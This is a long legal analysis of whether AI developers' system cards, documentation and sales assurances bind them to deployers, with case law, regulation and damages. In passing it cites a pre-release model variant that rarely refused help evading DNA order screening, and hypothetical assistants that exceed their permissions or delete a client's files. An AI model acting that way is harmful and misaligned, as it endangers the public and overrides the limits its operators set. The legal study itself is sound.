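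Advice to test or add protection has the most effect when it concerns something the deployer controls. In long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately throughout in 60% of cases through the API and in 94% on claude.ai. Anthropic saw a similar gap in child safety, and in that section it encourages API developers "to apply system prompt safeguards". A counselling service that ignored this advice could not fairly complain that its assistant did worse than claude.ai. A service that followed it by writing its own safeguards would still have no promise of 94%, because that result came with Anthropic's instructions. Advice to the customer would not, however, excuse a developer that had misreported its own results.

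The date of a warning matters too. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September. On 9 September it expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". A deployer that signed on 5 September could argue that the later text does not change what OpenAI had told it. OpenAI would answer that the original card was already cautiously worded, and that the deployer kept buying access after the change.

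### Undertakings about what the developer will do

In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic writes that under its Responsible Scaling Policy "we commit to regularly evaluate our models against catastrophic risk thresholds". A court would probably find no intention to contract with customers, even though "we commit", taken alone, is as strong as any verb in the decided cases. The sentence is about how Anthropic governs itself and is addressed to the public. A firm that buys a coding model would not normally think it had bought a right to make Anthropic publish its evaluations, and it would struggle to show a loss if Anthropic stopped.

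Small changes in wording can alter what a commitment covers. Anthropic's February 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 included a commitment about "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. Within days Anthropic changed this to "all future frontier models", explaining that it was matching the wording of its original commitment in an earlier card. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* leaves the company more room by describing its protocols as "our current understanding of and approach" to severe risks.

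A developer may also make its undertaking to someone other than its customers. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to publish information about its models' capabilities, limitations and risks. Fortune (2025) reported the following April that Google had still not published a model card for its latest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that the company said one was "forthcoming". A deployer that had bought access by then could not have enforced the pledge, because Google had made it to governments and had not asked any customer to sign a contract in return.

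Promises of notice are different because they are for customers. When a developer retires a model, a deployer has to move its product to another one and test it again, so notice has obvious commercial value. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, compared what model providers state in their documentation with what they agree to in their terms:

| Provider | Notice stated in the documentation | What the terms say |
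|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, less for some variants | OpenAI may update its services, and customers may leave if it materially reduces functionality |
| Google | None for stable versions, 2 weeks for previews | Google may discontinue an API at any time without liability |
| Mistral | 6 months for generally available models, otherwise 1 month | Reasonable notice before discontinuing, with no number of days |
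| Anthropic | 60 days | Either a longer or shorter relationship is possible, because the contract allows termination on 30 days' notice |

None of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would remain stable or that the provider would announce changes to it. In the two cases where Facchini could compare the stated notice with the actual notice, the providers gave less than they had stated. Mistral gave three months' notice for one of its models, and OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1. OpenAI gave no reason, although its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance. One person coded the documents with help from a language model, so some details may be open to dispute.

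A statement in the documentation that customers will get 60 days' notice before the service ends is precise, and the developer can easily keep to it. A deployer that can prove it chose the model because of that statement has a better argument for a collateral promise than it would have with almost anything in a system card. The developer would reply that customers know it can edit its documentation, and that the parties dealt with ending the service in the signed terms. A deployer that needs the notice would be safer asking for it in the main contract.

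### A new model under an old name

A developer may also change a model without retiring its name. Facchini had models from five providers decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the exercise over 13 months. Of the four models in the first round, only GPT-4.1 was still available under its original name a year later. Its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth, and its overall pattern of bias had changed by more than chance would explain. The 2025 data do not identify the model that answered, so the study cannot establish why the behaviour changed. The study also covers only one kind of bias in one task, and other safety behaviour may be more or less stable.

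Sometimes the developer announces the substitution. Facchini found in Google's changelog that Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 8 October 2026. A company that chose 3.7 Flash to answer customers in Portuguese and Hindi, and never changed its code, has since been using 3.8 Flash, which did 5.4 points worse on Google's multilingual safety test.

The company would get little from the old model card, because Google's results for 3.7 Flash were a report about that model and remain true. But the card could also be read as promising that the model sold under that name is the one that produced the results, which is less than promising a particular rate. Customers have good reason to assume this when they pick a dated or numbered version. Section 2-313 offers some support, because a description of goods that forms part of the bargain creates a warranty that the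 goods will match it, and a model's name is arguably a description. Google would point to its changelog and its contractual right to discontinue the model. The company would also have to overcome doubt about whether the section covers online models.

The card itself may change as well. One copy of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) mentions support for agentic video understanding, but another copy, also labelled "Published: August 2026", does not. OpenAI lists its main changes in dated logs, which makes it easier to prove what a deployer read. When it updated two models on 7 October and kept their names, it also published a new card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). OpenAI had first described these models in an appendix to its Astra card on 22 September, so a deployer that relied on that appendix had a new document to read 15 days later.

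Safeguards can change during the final weeks of testing. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of the model, tested with its external biological filters switched off, that rarely refused requests to help evade the screening of dangerous DNA orders. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every time. Variants with the full production safeguards refused throughout. A developer that quoted an early variant's result in the released model's card would repeat Esso's mistake, and would probably break a promise of reasonable care.

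### Documents that the law requires

Developers publish some of this material because they have to. Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. It must also give documentation to businesses that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. That documentation must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and help them meet their own duties under the Act. A business that only uses a finished AI product is not entitled to it.

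Annex XII to the Act sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, licence and the type and origin of its training data, but not test results. Models under free and open-source licences are mostly exempt from both documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

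Article 53 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories, which include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agree to keep the documentation up to date, to keep old versions for ten years and, except in exceptional circumstances, to answer a downstream business's request for necessary further information within 14 days. The right to request information is useful to a deployer because a reply to its own question is much more likely to be a promise than a line in a public card is. Neither the code nor the Act entitles the deployer to notice of a change to the model.

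California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. When they release such a model or a substantially modified version of it, they must publish a transparency report, which may be part of a system card. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, publish a safety framework and comply with it.

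SB 53 also bans developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their frontier models, or about how they manage that risk. Large developers must not mislead people about whether they comply with their own frameworks. Both bans exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage, through a weapon of mass destruction, a model carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or a model escaping control. Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

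The California law therefore gives some force to undertakings that customers could not enforce, but only the state can enforce them. Anthropic describes a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, as its framework for complying with both the California act and the EU code. The "we commit" sentence is about its Responsible Scaling Policy, so California may not be able to hold Anthropic to that sentence as part of the required framework.

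A developer might argue that it published a statement to obey the law, not to offer its customers anything. This seems right for a summary of catastrophic risk that the statute requires. A reasonable business would see such a summary as a disclosure to the public, and would take it as a promise only if there were some further sign, such as a direct answer from the developer.

The argument is weaker for the rest of a card. The EU requires documentation for downstream businesses so that they can rely on it when they build. A legal duty to publish also causes no difficulty over consideration, because the deployer provides that by signing the main contract. And most of the statements a deployer would want to enforce are voluntary. Neither law requires OpenAI to tell its customers how often Astra takes destructive actions in a simulated office, or Anthropic to publish harmlessness scores for claude.ai.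 A developer that volunteers such figures in a document it also uses to win customers is in a position closer to that of the harvester manufacturer with its brochure. A developer that wanted to rely on its legal duty would do better to publish the required material separately, since a customer reading a card of more than 200 pages can't tell which pages the law required.

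## Contract terms that shut out earlier assurances

A deployer that finds a firm assurance in a system card, or gets one in reply to a questionnaire, still has to accept a contract before it can use the model. The developer or reseller writes that contract, which usually provides that nothing outside it is binding. This is often the biggest obstacle to enforcing a good assurance. OpenAI's terms may have the opposite effect, because one of their warranties is broad enough to make parts of a system card terms of the contract.

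### What three developers offer

The table compares OpenAI's Services Agreement, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the October 2025 Google Cloud terms (Google, 2025). All three are standard terms, and large customers can sometimes get better ones. For example, Google gives US government buyers a warranty about its services and software that its standard terms lack.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
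|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty about the service | It will conform "in all material respects with the Documentation" | None, though Anthropic agrees to comply with the law | None, though Google warrants that it will comply with the law |
| "Documentation" | Whatever documentation OpenAI gives the customer or makes public | Not defined | What Google generally makes available to customers for use with its services, as updated |
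| Disclaimer | "As is", subject to the warranty | "As is", with no promise that outputs are accurate or complete | No other warranties of any kind |
| Entire agreement | Replaces earlier and simultaneous agreements and communications, written or oral | Replaces "all other understandings or agreements" about the services | Replaces other agreements, and each side states that it relied on nothing else |
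| Changes | OpenAI may update the services, and the customer may leave if functionality falls materially | Anthropic may change the terms, or end the contract, on 30 days' notice | Google may make reasonable updates, and gives 12 months' notice before ending a service without a similar replacement, with exceptions |
| Liability cap | 12 months' payments, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, except for fraud |
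| Governing law | Irish for customers in the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the UK, otherwise Californian | The same as OpenAI | Californian, unless the customer's billing region changes it |

Some common assurances are already in these contracts. Anthropic agrees not to train its models on a business customer's inputs and outputs, and OpenAI agrees not to use them to improve its services without the customer's consent. So a deployer that was told "we never train on your data" will usually not need a collateral contract.

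Google's 12 months' notice covers only a "Service" or its material functionality, and Google could argue that one model among many is neither. It also excludes previews, and Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* lists several Gemini models as previews, including Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Google and Anthropic both promise to comply with the laws that apply to their provision of the service. If either failed to give a deployer the documentation that Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires, the deployer could argue that the developer had broken the main contract as well as the Act. No court seems to have decided this, but the deployer could make the argument without a separate promise or a regulator willing to act.

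### Is a system card "Documentation"?

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement defines Documentation as "the documentation OpenAI provides to Customer or otherwise makes publicly available", and a version for US government buyers approved in April 2026 uses the same definition. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026) dates the current general agreement between the two, to 1 January 2026. It seems unlikely that OpenAI dropped the warranty for ordinary customers and kept it for the government, but a deployer should check its own copy.

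On a literal reading, the definition covers a system card, because OpenAI publishes the card and it documents a model that OpenAI sells. OpenAI could easily have limited the definition to material "for use with the Services", as Google did. OpenAI's earlier *Business Terms* used the ordinary word "documentation" without defining it, which also suggests that the company did not have one set of manuals in mind. California's rule of reading unresolved ambiguities against the drafter would also help the deployer. Anthropic's terms exclude that rule by providing that neither side counts as the drafter, but OpenAI's do not.

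OpenAI would answer that, in the software trade, "documentation" means the guides that explain how to use a product. Its agreement supports this reading in one place, where it refers customers to the Documentation for their usage limits. A card written partly for researchers and regulators looks different from a page on how to call the API. A judge might also doubt that OpenAI meant one short clause to warrant several hundred statements about weapons, deception and test scores.

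The argument seems strongest for passages that describe how the service works. If, for some customers, OpenAI stopped the tool-use monitoring described in its GPT-6 Astra card, the service would no longer match the description, and it would not matter whether OpenAI had intended to make a promise. The warranty also lasts for the whole contract term, whereas without it a court might read the same sentence as a statement about launch day.

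It is harder to say when a service conforms to a test result. A service conforms to OpenAI's 99.79% prompt-injection score for Astra if the model supplied is the one tested, or perhaps if it would still score about the same on the same test. It doesn't have to resist 99.79% of the attacks that a particular freight company faces. The warnings in a card are presumably documentation too, so a model that fails in ways the card describes conforms to it.

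Other terms in OpenAI's agreement narrow the warranty further. OpenAI does not promise that "Customer Content", which includes the model's outputs, will be accurate, and accepts no liability for it. If an assistant gives a tenant dangerous advice about a gas leak, OpenAI would rely on that term, and the deployer would have to show that the service failed to match its description in some other way, such as a missing safeguard. The warranty also does not cover beta products, because OpenAI's *Service Terms* exclude all representations and warranties for them.

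It is unclear whether the warranty refers to the card as it stood at signing or as OpenAI later edits it. Google's definition expressly includes updates, but OpenAI's does not mention them. A deployer could argue that OpenAI should not be able to cure a breach by rewriting the description.

### When the written contract is the whole contract

For Anthropic's and Google's customers, and for any assurance outside OpenAI's documentation, the next issue is the entire agreement clause. The leading English decision is *Inntrepreneur Pub Co v East Crown* (2000). A pub tenant had agreed to buy its beer from the landlord's chosen suppliers. When the landlord tried to enforce this, the tenant argued that the landlord had promised during negotiations to release it from the obligation by a certain date. The written agreement included an acknowledgement that it was the entire agreement between the parties.

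Mr Justice Lightman held that the clause defeated the claim. He explained that its purpose is to stop a party "threshing through the undergrowth" of the negotiations to find a remark on which to base a collateral warranty. In the clause, both sides promise that the document contains all the terms. A court can still hear evidence of the assurance, but the assurance has no contractual force even if the court finds that someone gave it.

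Suppose the insurer whose claims assistant deleted its files had bought directly from OpenAI after getting the engineer's email about permissions. Under OpenAI's terms, the agreement "supersedes all prior or contemporaneous agreements, communications and understandings". An English court applying *Inntrepreneur* would probably hold that the email had no effect as a promise, however firm its wording and however clearly the insurer had relied on it.

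A clause in this form does not prevent a claim that the email was a false statement of fact. Lightman J said so, and the Court of Appeal took the same approach in *AXA Sun Life v Campbell Martin* (2011). The clause in that case replaced prior "representations" as well as promises, but the court read "representations" in context as meaning statements that might otherwise have been terms. A developer that wants to exclude misrepresentation claims must do so clearly. Google tries to do this by having each side agree that it has no remedy for "any statement, representation or warranty (whether made negligently or innocently)" that the agreement does not contain. OpenAI's and Anthropic's entire agreement clauses have no equivalent.

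OpenAI's clause covers earlier and simultaneous communications, so it doesn't obviously apply if a customer signs in January, receives an engineer's assurance in June, and pays for a new model because of it. OpenAI could reply that each new order incorporates the agreement again, with a new date. Anthropic's clause has no time limit, and both sides must sign any amendment that Anthropic doesn't post itself. In *MWB v Rock Advertising* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that a term requiring changes to be written and signed is effective, so an informal email would probably not amend a contract containing one.

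Lord Sumption added in *Rock* that most standard entire agreement clauses will not defeat a collateral agreement that can stand alone and has its own consideration. That seems to cover a paid side deal, such as one where the customer pays a separate fee for a private test report. It probably does not cover the ordinary collateral promise, whose only consideration is that the customer signed the contract containing the clause.

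### Two assurances that beat the printed terms

English courts have sometimes let a spoken assurance override the terms of a signed contract. In *City and Westminster Properties v Mudd* (1959), an antique dealer had been sleeping in a room at his shop when his landlords offered him a new lease that allowed only business use. Their agent told him that they would not object to his sleeping there if he signed. After he signed, the landlords tried to end the lease because he was living on the premises. Mr Justice Harman held them to the agent's promise.

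In *Evans v Andrea Merzario* (1976), an English company imported machines from Italy. The machines rusted easily, so the company's forwarding agents had always arranged for them to travel below deck. When the agents wanted to switch to containers, their representative assured the company that these would go below deck too. Through an oversight, one container travelled on deck and fell overboard. The agents' printed conditions let them carry the goods however they chose and exempted them from most liability.

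The Court of Appeal found for the importer. Lord Denning treated the assurance as a collateral contract, while Lord Justice Roskill and Lord Justice Geoffrey Lane thought there was one contract, partly spoken and partly written. On either view, the agents could not use their printed conditions to escape the promise, because that would have made it worthless.

A deployer's lawyers would want to cite *Merzario* for this last point. A developer that tells a hospital it will delete patient data within a day, then relies on a printed right to keep data for 30 days, acts much as the forwarding agents did. But neither decision depended on an entire agreement clause. In both cases the printed terms contradicted the assurance, whereas in an entire agreement clause the parties agree that no such assurance has any force. *Inntrepreneur* is therefore the closer authority for AI contracts, and *Merzario*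 helps deployers mainly where the written terms lack such a clause or the developer is not a party to them.

Australian courts are stricter about contradiction. In *Hoyt's v Spencer* (1919), a four-year sublease let the landlord end it at any time on four weeks' notice. The tenant said it had signed because the landlord promised not to give notice unless the head landlord required it. The landlord gave notice anyway. The High Court held that a collateral promise is enforceable only if it is consistent with the main contract and leaves all its terms in full effect. This promise took away most of the landlord's right to end the sublease, so it was unenforceable.

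Mudd would presumably have lost in Australia. An AI deployer would have trouble with several familiar assurances too:

- "We will keep this model available until the end of 2028" contradicts Anthropic's right to end the contract on 30 days' notice.
- "It is suitable for your gas-emergency helpline" may contradict Google's ban on uses in which a failure would reasonably be expected to cause death or injury.
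- "You can rely on its answers without checking them" contradicts Anthropic's term that customers must not rely on factual statements in outputs without checking.

An assurance is more likely to bind if it concerns a matter that the contract leaves open. For example, "We tested this version against hidden instructions in invoices" does not conflict with any written right, whether or not it is true. If the contract disclaims all warranties, even this assurance is less certain to bind, because the developer can argue that any extra warranty contradicts the disclaimer.

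The Supreme Court of Canada took a similar approach to *Hoyt's* in *Hawrish v Bank of Montreal* (1969), but Canadian courts have left more room for exceptions. In *Gallen v Allstate Grain* (1984), a seed seller had told farmers that buckwheat would grow quickly and smother the weeds, but the weeds overran the crop. Under the printed contract, the seller gave no warranty about the seed's productiveness or any other matter. British Columbia's Court of Appeal upheld the farmers' claim. Mr Justice Lambert treated the rule against contradiction as a strong presumption that is weaker when the spoken promise is specific and the printed exclusion is general. A deployer that received a specific answer to a specific question could cite the case against a developer's standard disclaimer.

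### The American rules

Most American states reach a similar result through two sections of the Uniform Commercial Code. Section 2-202 contains the parol evidence rule. If the parties meant a document as the final statement of certain terms, neither can contradict those terms with evidence of an earlier agreement or of a spoken one made at the same time. They can use such evidence to add consistent terms, unless the court finds that they meant the document to be the complete and exclusive statement of their agreement. An entire agreement clause, which American lawyers usually call a merger clause, is strong evidence that they did.

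Under section 2-316, if a contract contains both an express warranty and words disclaiming it, a court should read them together where that is reasonable. Otherwise the disclaimer fails, because a seller should not be able to make a promise and take it back in the same contract. To exclude the implied warranty of merchantability, which is roughly a promise that the goods are of ordinary quality, a written contract must use the word "merchantability" and make the exclusion conspicuous. This is why developers usually put these passages of their terms in capital letters.

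Section 2-316 makes its protection of express warranties subject to section 2-202, so a warranty inside the document survives the disclaimer, but an engineer's spoken warranty may be kept out of the contract. OpenAI's "as is" clause therefore doesn't defeat its promise about its documentation, and probably wouldn't have even if OpenAI had not made the clause subject to that promise. The insurer's email is at risk of exclusion under section 2-202. The insurer could still argue that the email only adds to the agreement, but OpenAI would point to its merger clause.

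Even if the Code does not cover a model supplied over the internet, a similar parol evidence rule applies under general contract law in California and elsewhere. The rule has an exception for fraud. In *Riverisland v Fresno-Madera* (2013), the California Supreme Court held that a party can use outside evidence to show that the other side tricked it into signing, even if the false statement contradicts the document. In *New England Country Foods v VanLaw* (2025), the court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury, though it may limit damages for an ordinary breach. A developer that knew its model ignored permissions, but told a customer that the model respected them, could not expect its standard terms to protect it fully.

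### The reasonableness test in England

Two English statutes let a court strike down some of these clauses. Under section 3 of the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business that contracts on its own written standard terms cannot exclude or limit its liability for breach unless the term is reasonable. Section 3 of the Misrepresentation Act 1967 applies the same test to any term that excludes or restricts liability for misrepresentation, standard or not. In both cases the party relying on the term must prove that it was reasonable when the parties made the contract. Courts consider the parties' bargaining power and whether the customer knew of the term or could have bought elsewhere without a similar one. For a cap on damages, they also consider the supplier's resources and whether it could have insured against the liability.

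A plain entire agreement clause is hard to challenge under these provisions because it defines the terms and does not obviously excuse anyone for breaking them. Google's statement that the customer relied on nothing outside the contract is easier to challenge. In *First Tower Trustees v CDS* (2018), a landlord answered a prospective tenant's written enquiries about environmental problems and did not correct its answers after learning of asbestos in the building. In the lease, the tenant acknowledged that it had not relied on any statement by the landlord. The Court of Appeal held that this acknowledgement was subject to the Misrepresentation Act and was unreasonable, since it would have made the enquiries and answers pointless.

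A security questionnaire serves much the same purpose as a tenant's enquiries. The customer asks because it can't find out for itself, and the developer knows that the customer will use the answers. A developer could distinguish the case on the grounds that written enquiries are long established in property deals and that an AI buyer can demand a warranty in the contract. The comparison still seems sound for a deployer that received a specific, false answer to its questionnaire.

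Businesses have had mixed results with clauses that limit liability for software:

- In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), faulty software overstated a council's population and cost it about £1.3 million. The court refused to apply a £100,000 cap, partly because the supplier was far larger and had insurance of £50 million.
- In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a supplier's exclusions although the customer was claiming millions of pounds. The two companies had roughly equal bargaining power and had negotiated over price, and the customer used similar terms in its own sales.

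A small firm that clicks to accept a developer's terms seems closer to the council's position than to Watford's, although a cap of 12 months' fees is standard across the market and the firm can budget for it. A bank that negotiated a discount seems closer to Watford's.

The 1977 Act's reasonableness test will not apply to many British deployers, because OpenAI and Anthropic both choose Irish law for customers in the UK and the Act does not normally control a contract under foreign law. The Act still applies if a party imposed the choice of law wholly or mainly to evade it, but that would be difficult to prove against a company that uses the same law for customers across Europe. The Misrepresentation Act is part of English law, so it would not govern a contract under Irish law either. Section 46 of Ireland's Sale of Goods and Supply of Services Act 1980 contains a similar rule, so a clause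 excluding liability for misrepresentation must still be fair and reasonable. Ireland has no general equivalent of the 1977 Act for contracts between businesses.

The law that governs a Google customer's contract depends on the customer's billing address, because Google's *Regional Modifications* replace the default choice of Californian law for some regions.

A claim under OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms would normally go to arbitration if the parties could not settle it, so many disputes over whether an entire agreement clause excludes a developer's earlier assurances could end without a public decision.

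### A deployer that bought through a reseller

The insurer in the original example bought from a cloud platform, and its email came from the developer. The developer's standard terms could still affect the insurer, because it may have accepted them without much noticing, even though it never signed them.

Developers commonly require customers who buy through a reseller to contract with the developer as well. Under terms that Anthropic (2024) wrote for Google's Vertex platform, a customer had an agreement directly with Anthropic from the day it consented or first used the service, whichever came first. Anthropic (2024) had a similar agreement for Amazon's Bedrock platform. US government customers that order through the reseller Carahsoft also contract with Anthropic, under another version of its *Commercial Terms of Service*. OpenAI defines order forms to include those a customer signs with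 a reseller, and the customer accepts OpenAI's agreement by accepting the order. Google applies its cloud terms to most customers of independent resellers.

#### The insurer clicked "accept"

Suppose the engineer sent the email on 1 March, the insurer signed with the platform on 10 March, and one of the insurer's software staff enabled the model on 20 March by accepting the developer's terms on a screen. A collateral contract may well have existed from 10 to 20 March. The developer's terms then replaced all other understandings between the developer and the insurer about the service, and a later contract can cancel an earlier one. The insurer might argue that this employee had no authority to give up a valuable promise, but that argument is weak if the insurer gave the employee the account and the job of setting up the model.

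If the developer was OpenAI, an insurer that accepted the terms could no longer rely on the email, but it would get a documentation warranty directly from OpenAI, covering whatever the published documents describe.

#### The insurer only used the model

If nobody clicked to accept the terms, the developer has to show that using the model amounted to acceptance. Google tells its customers that continued use after a change to its terms counts as acceptance, and Anthropic treats first access as acceptance. English courts ask whether the developer gave reasonable notice of the terms before or when the contract was made, and American courts ask much the same. In *Specht v Netscape* (2002), a federal appeal court refused to enforce licence terms that users could see only by scrolling past the download button. In *Nguyen v Barnes & Noble* (2014), another held that a link at the foot of each web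 page was not enough notice without something more to draw attention to it.

Both claimants were consumers, and a court would expect more of an insurer with a procurement department. If the platform's order page named the developer's terms and linked to them, the insurer would probably be bound. If the terms were mentioned only in a schedule to a cloud agreement signed years before the model existed, the insurer would have a reasonable chance of showing that it never agreed to them.

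#### The insurer never dealt with the developer's terms

The insurer's main contract may be with someone other than the developer. This can happen when a platform sells the model solely on its own terms, or when the insurer buys a finished claims product from a software company that has its own contract with the developer. The developer can then rely much less on *Inntrepreneur*. The platform's entire agreement clause records only that the insurer and the platform have no other terms between them. It does not rule out a contract between the insurer and someone else, so a separate promise by the developer, like the paint maker's in *Shanklin Pier*, can stand beside it.

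The developer might try to rely on protective clauses in the platform's contract with the customer. In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 allows this if the contract is meant to benefit the developer, which depends on its exact wording. OpenAI and Anthropic both extend their liability limits to their "licensors". If the platform does the same, a developer that licenses its model to the platform may be covered. Google's standard terms limit only the two parties' liability and give outsiders no benefits unless they expressly say so, so a developer selling through Google would need its own terms.

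The developer could still use Google's clause as evidence against the insurer. By accepting the clause, the insurer states that it relied on no statement outside the contract, and the developer would argue that this contradicts the insurer's claim to have signed because of an email. The insurer should answer that it was telling Google only that it had not relied on Google's own statements. A court would probably accept this if the insurer's internal approval mentions the email, but might not if the insurer has no other evidence that it relied on the email.

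Under Australian law the insurer would also have to address the rule in *Hoyt's*, which protects the main contract. A developer's promise to pay if the model exceeds its permissions does not change what the platform owes. The rule therefore seems to have less force when the insurer's two contracts are with different companies, though *Hoyt's* involved only a landlord and a tenant.

### Does the developer's cap cover the assurance?

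If the insurer accepted the developer's terms but got around the entire agreement clause, the liability cap might still limit its damages, depending on the wording. Anthropic limits damages "arising out of or related to" its terms, whatever the legal basis of the claim, and Google's wording is nearly as broad. Both would probably cover a collateral promise about the same service. OpenAI caps each side's total liability "under the Agreement", so a deployer could argue that the cap does not apply to a collateral contract because it is a separate agreement. OpenAI would reply that the parties can hardly have meant to limit liability for promises in the agreement and leave it unlimited for a promise in an email.

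A deployer that never accepted the developer's terms faces no cap on its claim against the developer, so it may, oddly, be better off than a customer that bought directly. The lack of a cap also gives the developer its best argument that it did not intend to be bound. A company that caps its liability at a year's fees in every signed contract would be unlikely to let an engineer accept unlimited liability by email, and a reasonable insurer would know that. The court would have to decide whether this shows that the engineer made no promise, or only that the developer should have controlled its emails better. The second view seems more convincing if the developer invited the question and knew that the insurer was waiting for the answer.

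A deployer buying directly can avoid most of these arguments by getting the assurance into the signed documents. OpenAI ranks the order form above the rest of its agreement, so a sentence in it about permissions or retention would override a conflicting standard term. Google ranks the order form above its general terms but below its data processing terms. An amendment signed by both sides will bind Anthropic. If the order form is with a reseller, the deployer should make sure that the developer has also agreed to the sentence, because a reseller cannot normally make promises on the developer's behalf without the developer's authority.

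## What a deployer recovers, and what it can claim if nothing was promised

A deployer that gets past the written terms still has to quantify its loss, and the amount depends on how the law classifies the developer's assurance. Suppose an energy supplier pays £1 million for a customer-service system because the developer told it that the system could safely issue refunds without staff approving each one. If that had been true, the system would have been worth £1.5 million to the supplier because of the saved wages. In fact the system sends refunds to the wrong people, so staff have to approve every one, and it is worth only £0.6 million.

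If the developer promised that the system could do this, the supplier recovers £1.5 million less £0.6 million, or £0.9 million. If the developer only made a false representation, damages aim to put the supplier where it would be if it had never signed, so they start from the price less the system's real value, which is £0.4 million. The £0.5 million difference is the gain the supplier expected from a good bargain.

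Misrepresentation gives the larger award if the supplier made a bad bargain. If the system had been worth only £0.8 million even with safe refunds, the supplier would recover £0.2 million for a broken promise and £0.4 million for a misrepresentation, because misrepresentation damages would also cover its overpayment. The developer will therefore attack the £1.5 million valuation. It might argue that a working system is worth the £1.0 million other customers pay for it, in which case both claims would start at £0.4 million. The supplier's best evidence for the higher value would be its wage bill for the staff who now approve refunds.

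The Court of Appeal's *Glossop Cartons and Print Ltd v. Contact (Print & Packaging) Ltd* (2021) concerned the sale of a packaging business and its premises. The sellers had lied about the electricity supply and flooding at one unit. The trial judge awarded £32,800 for that unit, the difference between its value as described and its true value, under a term that made the sellers liable for misleading replies to the buyers' written enquiries. The sellers argued that the unit would have been worth £250,000 as described and that the buyers had paid only £200,000. On those figures the flawed unit was worth £217,200, more than its price, so a claim based on the price would have shown no loss in the unit's value.

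### Profits, fines, customers and caps

A supplier suing on a promise can claim the profits that the system would have earned, provided the parties would have had that kind of loss in mind when they contracted. It cannot claim the saved wages as well, because the £1.5 million already includes them. For a misrepresentation, the court asks what the supplier would have earned by doing something else with its money. In *East v Maurer* (1991), a couple bought a hair salon after the seller falsely said that he would stop working regularly at his other salon nearby. The Court of Appeal compensated them for the profits they might have made from a different salon, not for the profits this one would have made without the competition.

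English courts are reluctant to let a business pass on a fine for its own wrongdoing. In *Safeway v Twigger* (2010), the Court of Appeal stopped a supermarket from recovering a competition penalty from the directors and employees it blamed. The energy supplier would have a better argument if its regulator fined it without finding any fault, and it should more easily recover the cost of tracing the lost refunds.

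The supplier can also claim what it reasonably paid to settle its customers' claims, if the developer should have expected such claims. Without a promise, it may have to seek a contribution from the developer instead. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) gives the example of an NHS trust that is liable to a patient for a defect in a diagnostic tool and seeks a share of the compensation from the tool's developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. That Act helps only if the developer is also liable to the patient. If the developer had made a binding promise to the trust, the trust could claim on it whether or not the patient could sue the developer.

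A cap of 12 months' fees, which is standard in developers' terms, can remove most of the difference between the two claims. The table assumes that the cap applies to both claims and that the supplier has no further losses.

| Time over which the supplier pays £1.0 million | Cap | Broken promise | Misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | £1.0 million | £0.9 million | £0.4 million |
| 2 years | £0.5 million | £0.5 million | £0.4 million |
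| 4 years | £0.25 million | £0.25 million | £0.25 million |

An English court would not apply the cap to a developer's own fraud.

### What the deployer has to prove

Pleading a different cause of action does not make up for weak evidence. In Counsel's *Khambay and another v Nijhar Trading*, the buyers of a development site pleaded deceit, negligent misstatement and a collateral contract over the same conversations, and lost on all three because they could not prove their allegations.

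The deployer first has to prove that the statement was made. If it came from a chatbot on the developer's website, the deployer needs the transcript, because the chatbot might answer the same question differently the next day. According to Slaughter and May, a court would probably treat the chatbot's answers as the business's own. A Canadian tribunal took that view after Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds.

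The deployer then has to show that the statement was false or that the developer broke its promise. If the developer flatly promised that something would never happen, one reliable log entry is enough. Otherwise the deployer will want to reproduce the failure, which may be difficult. If hidden text in a document makes the model misbehave one time in 50, twenty attempts would fail to reproduce the problem about two times in three, and an expert would need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The developer may also have retired the model by the time of a trial. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) therefore advises litigators to think early about preserving logs, model cards and test documents.

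The statement must also have mattered to the deployer's decision. If the deployer ran a pilot without failures, that is only weak evidence that it had stopped relying on the developer's statement, because a model that rarely fails can pass a small pilot by chance.

Loss is the hardest element to prove, because the same failure may come from the model, the deployer's instructions to it or the permissions the deployer gave it. What the deployer must prove also depends on the claim. An untrue statement about testing, such as "we have tested the model extensively", may be worth little as a promise, because the model might have behaved the same way after proper testing. It may be worth much more as a misrepresentation, supposedly the weaker claim, because the deployer only has to show that it would not have signed had it known the truth.

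### Claims that need no promise

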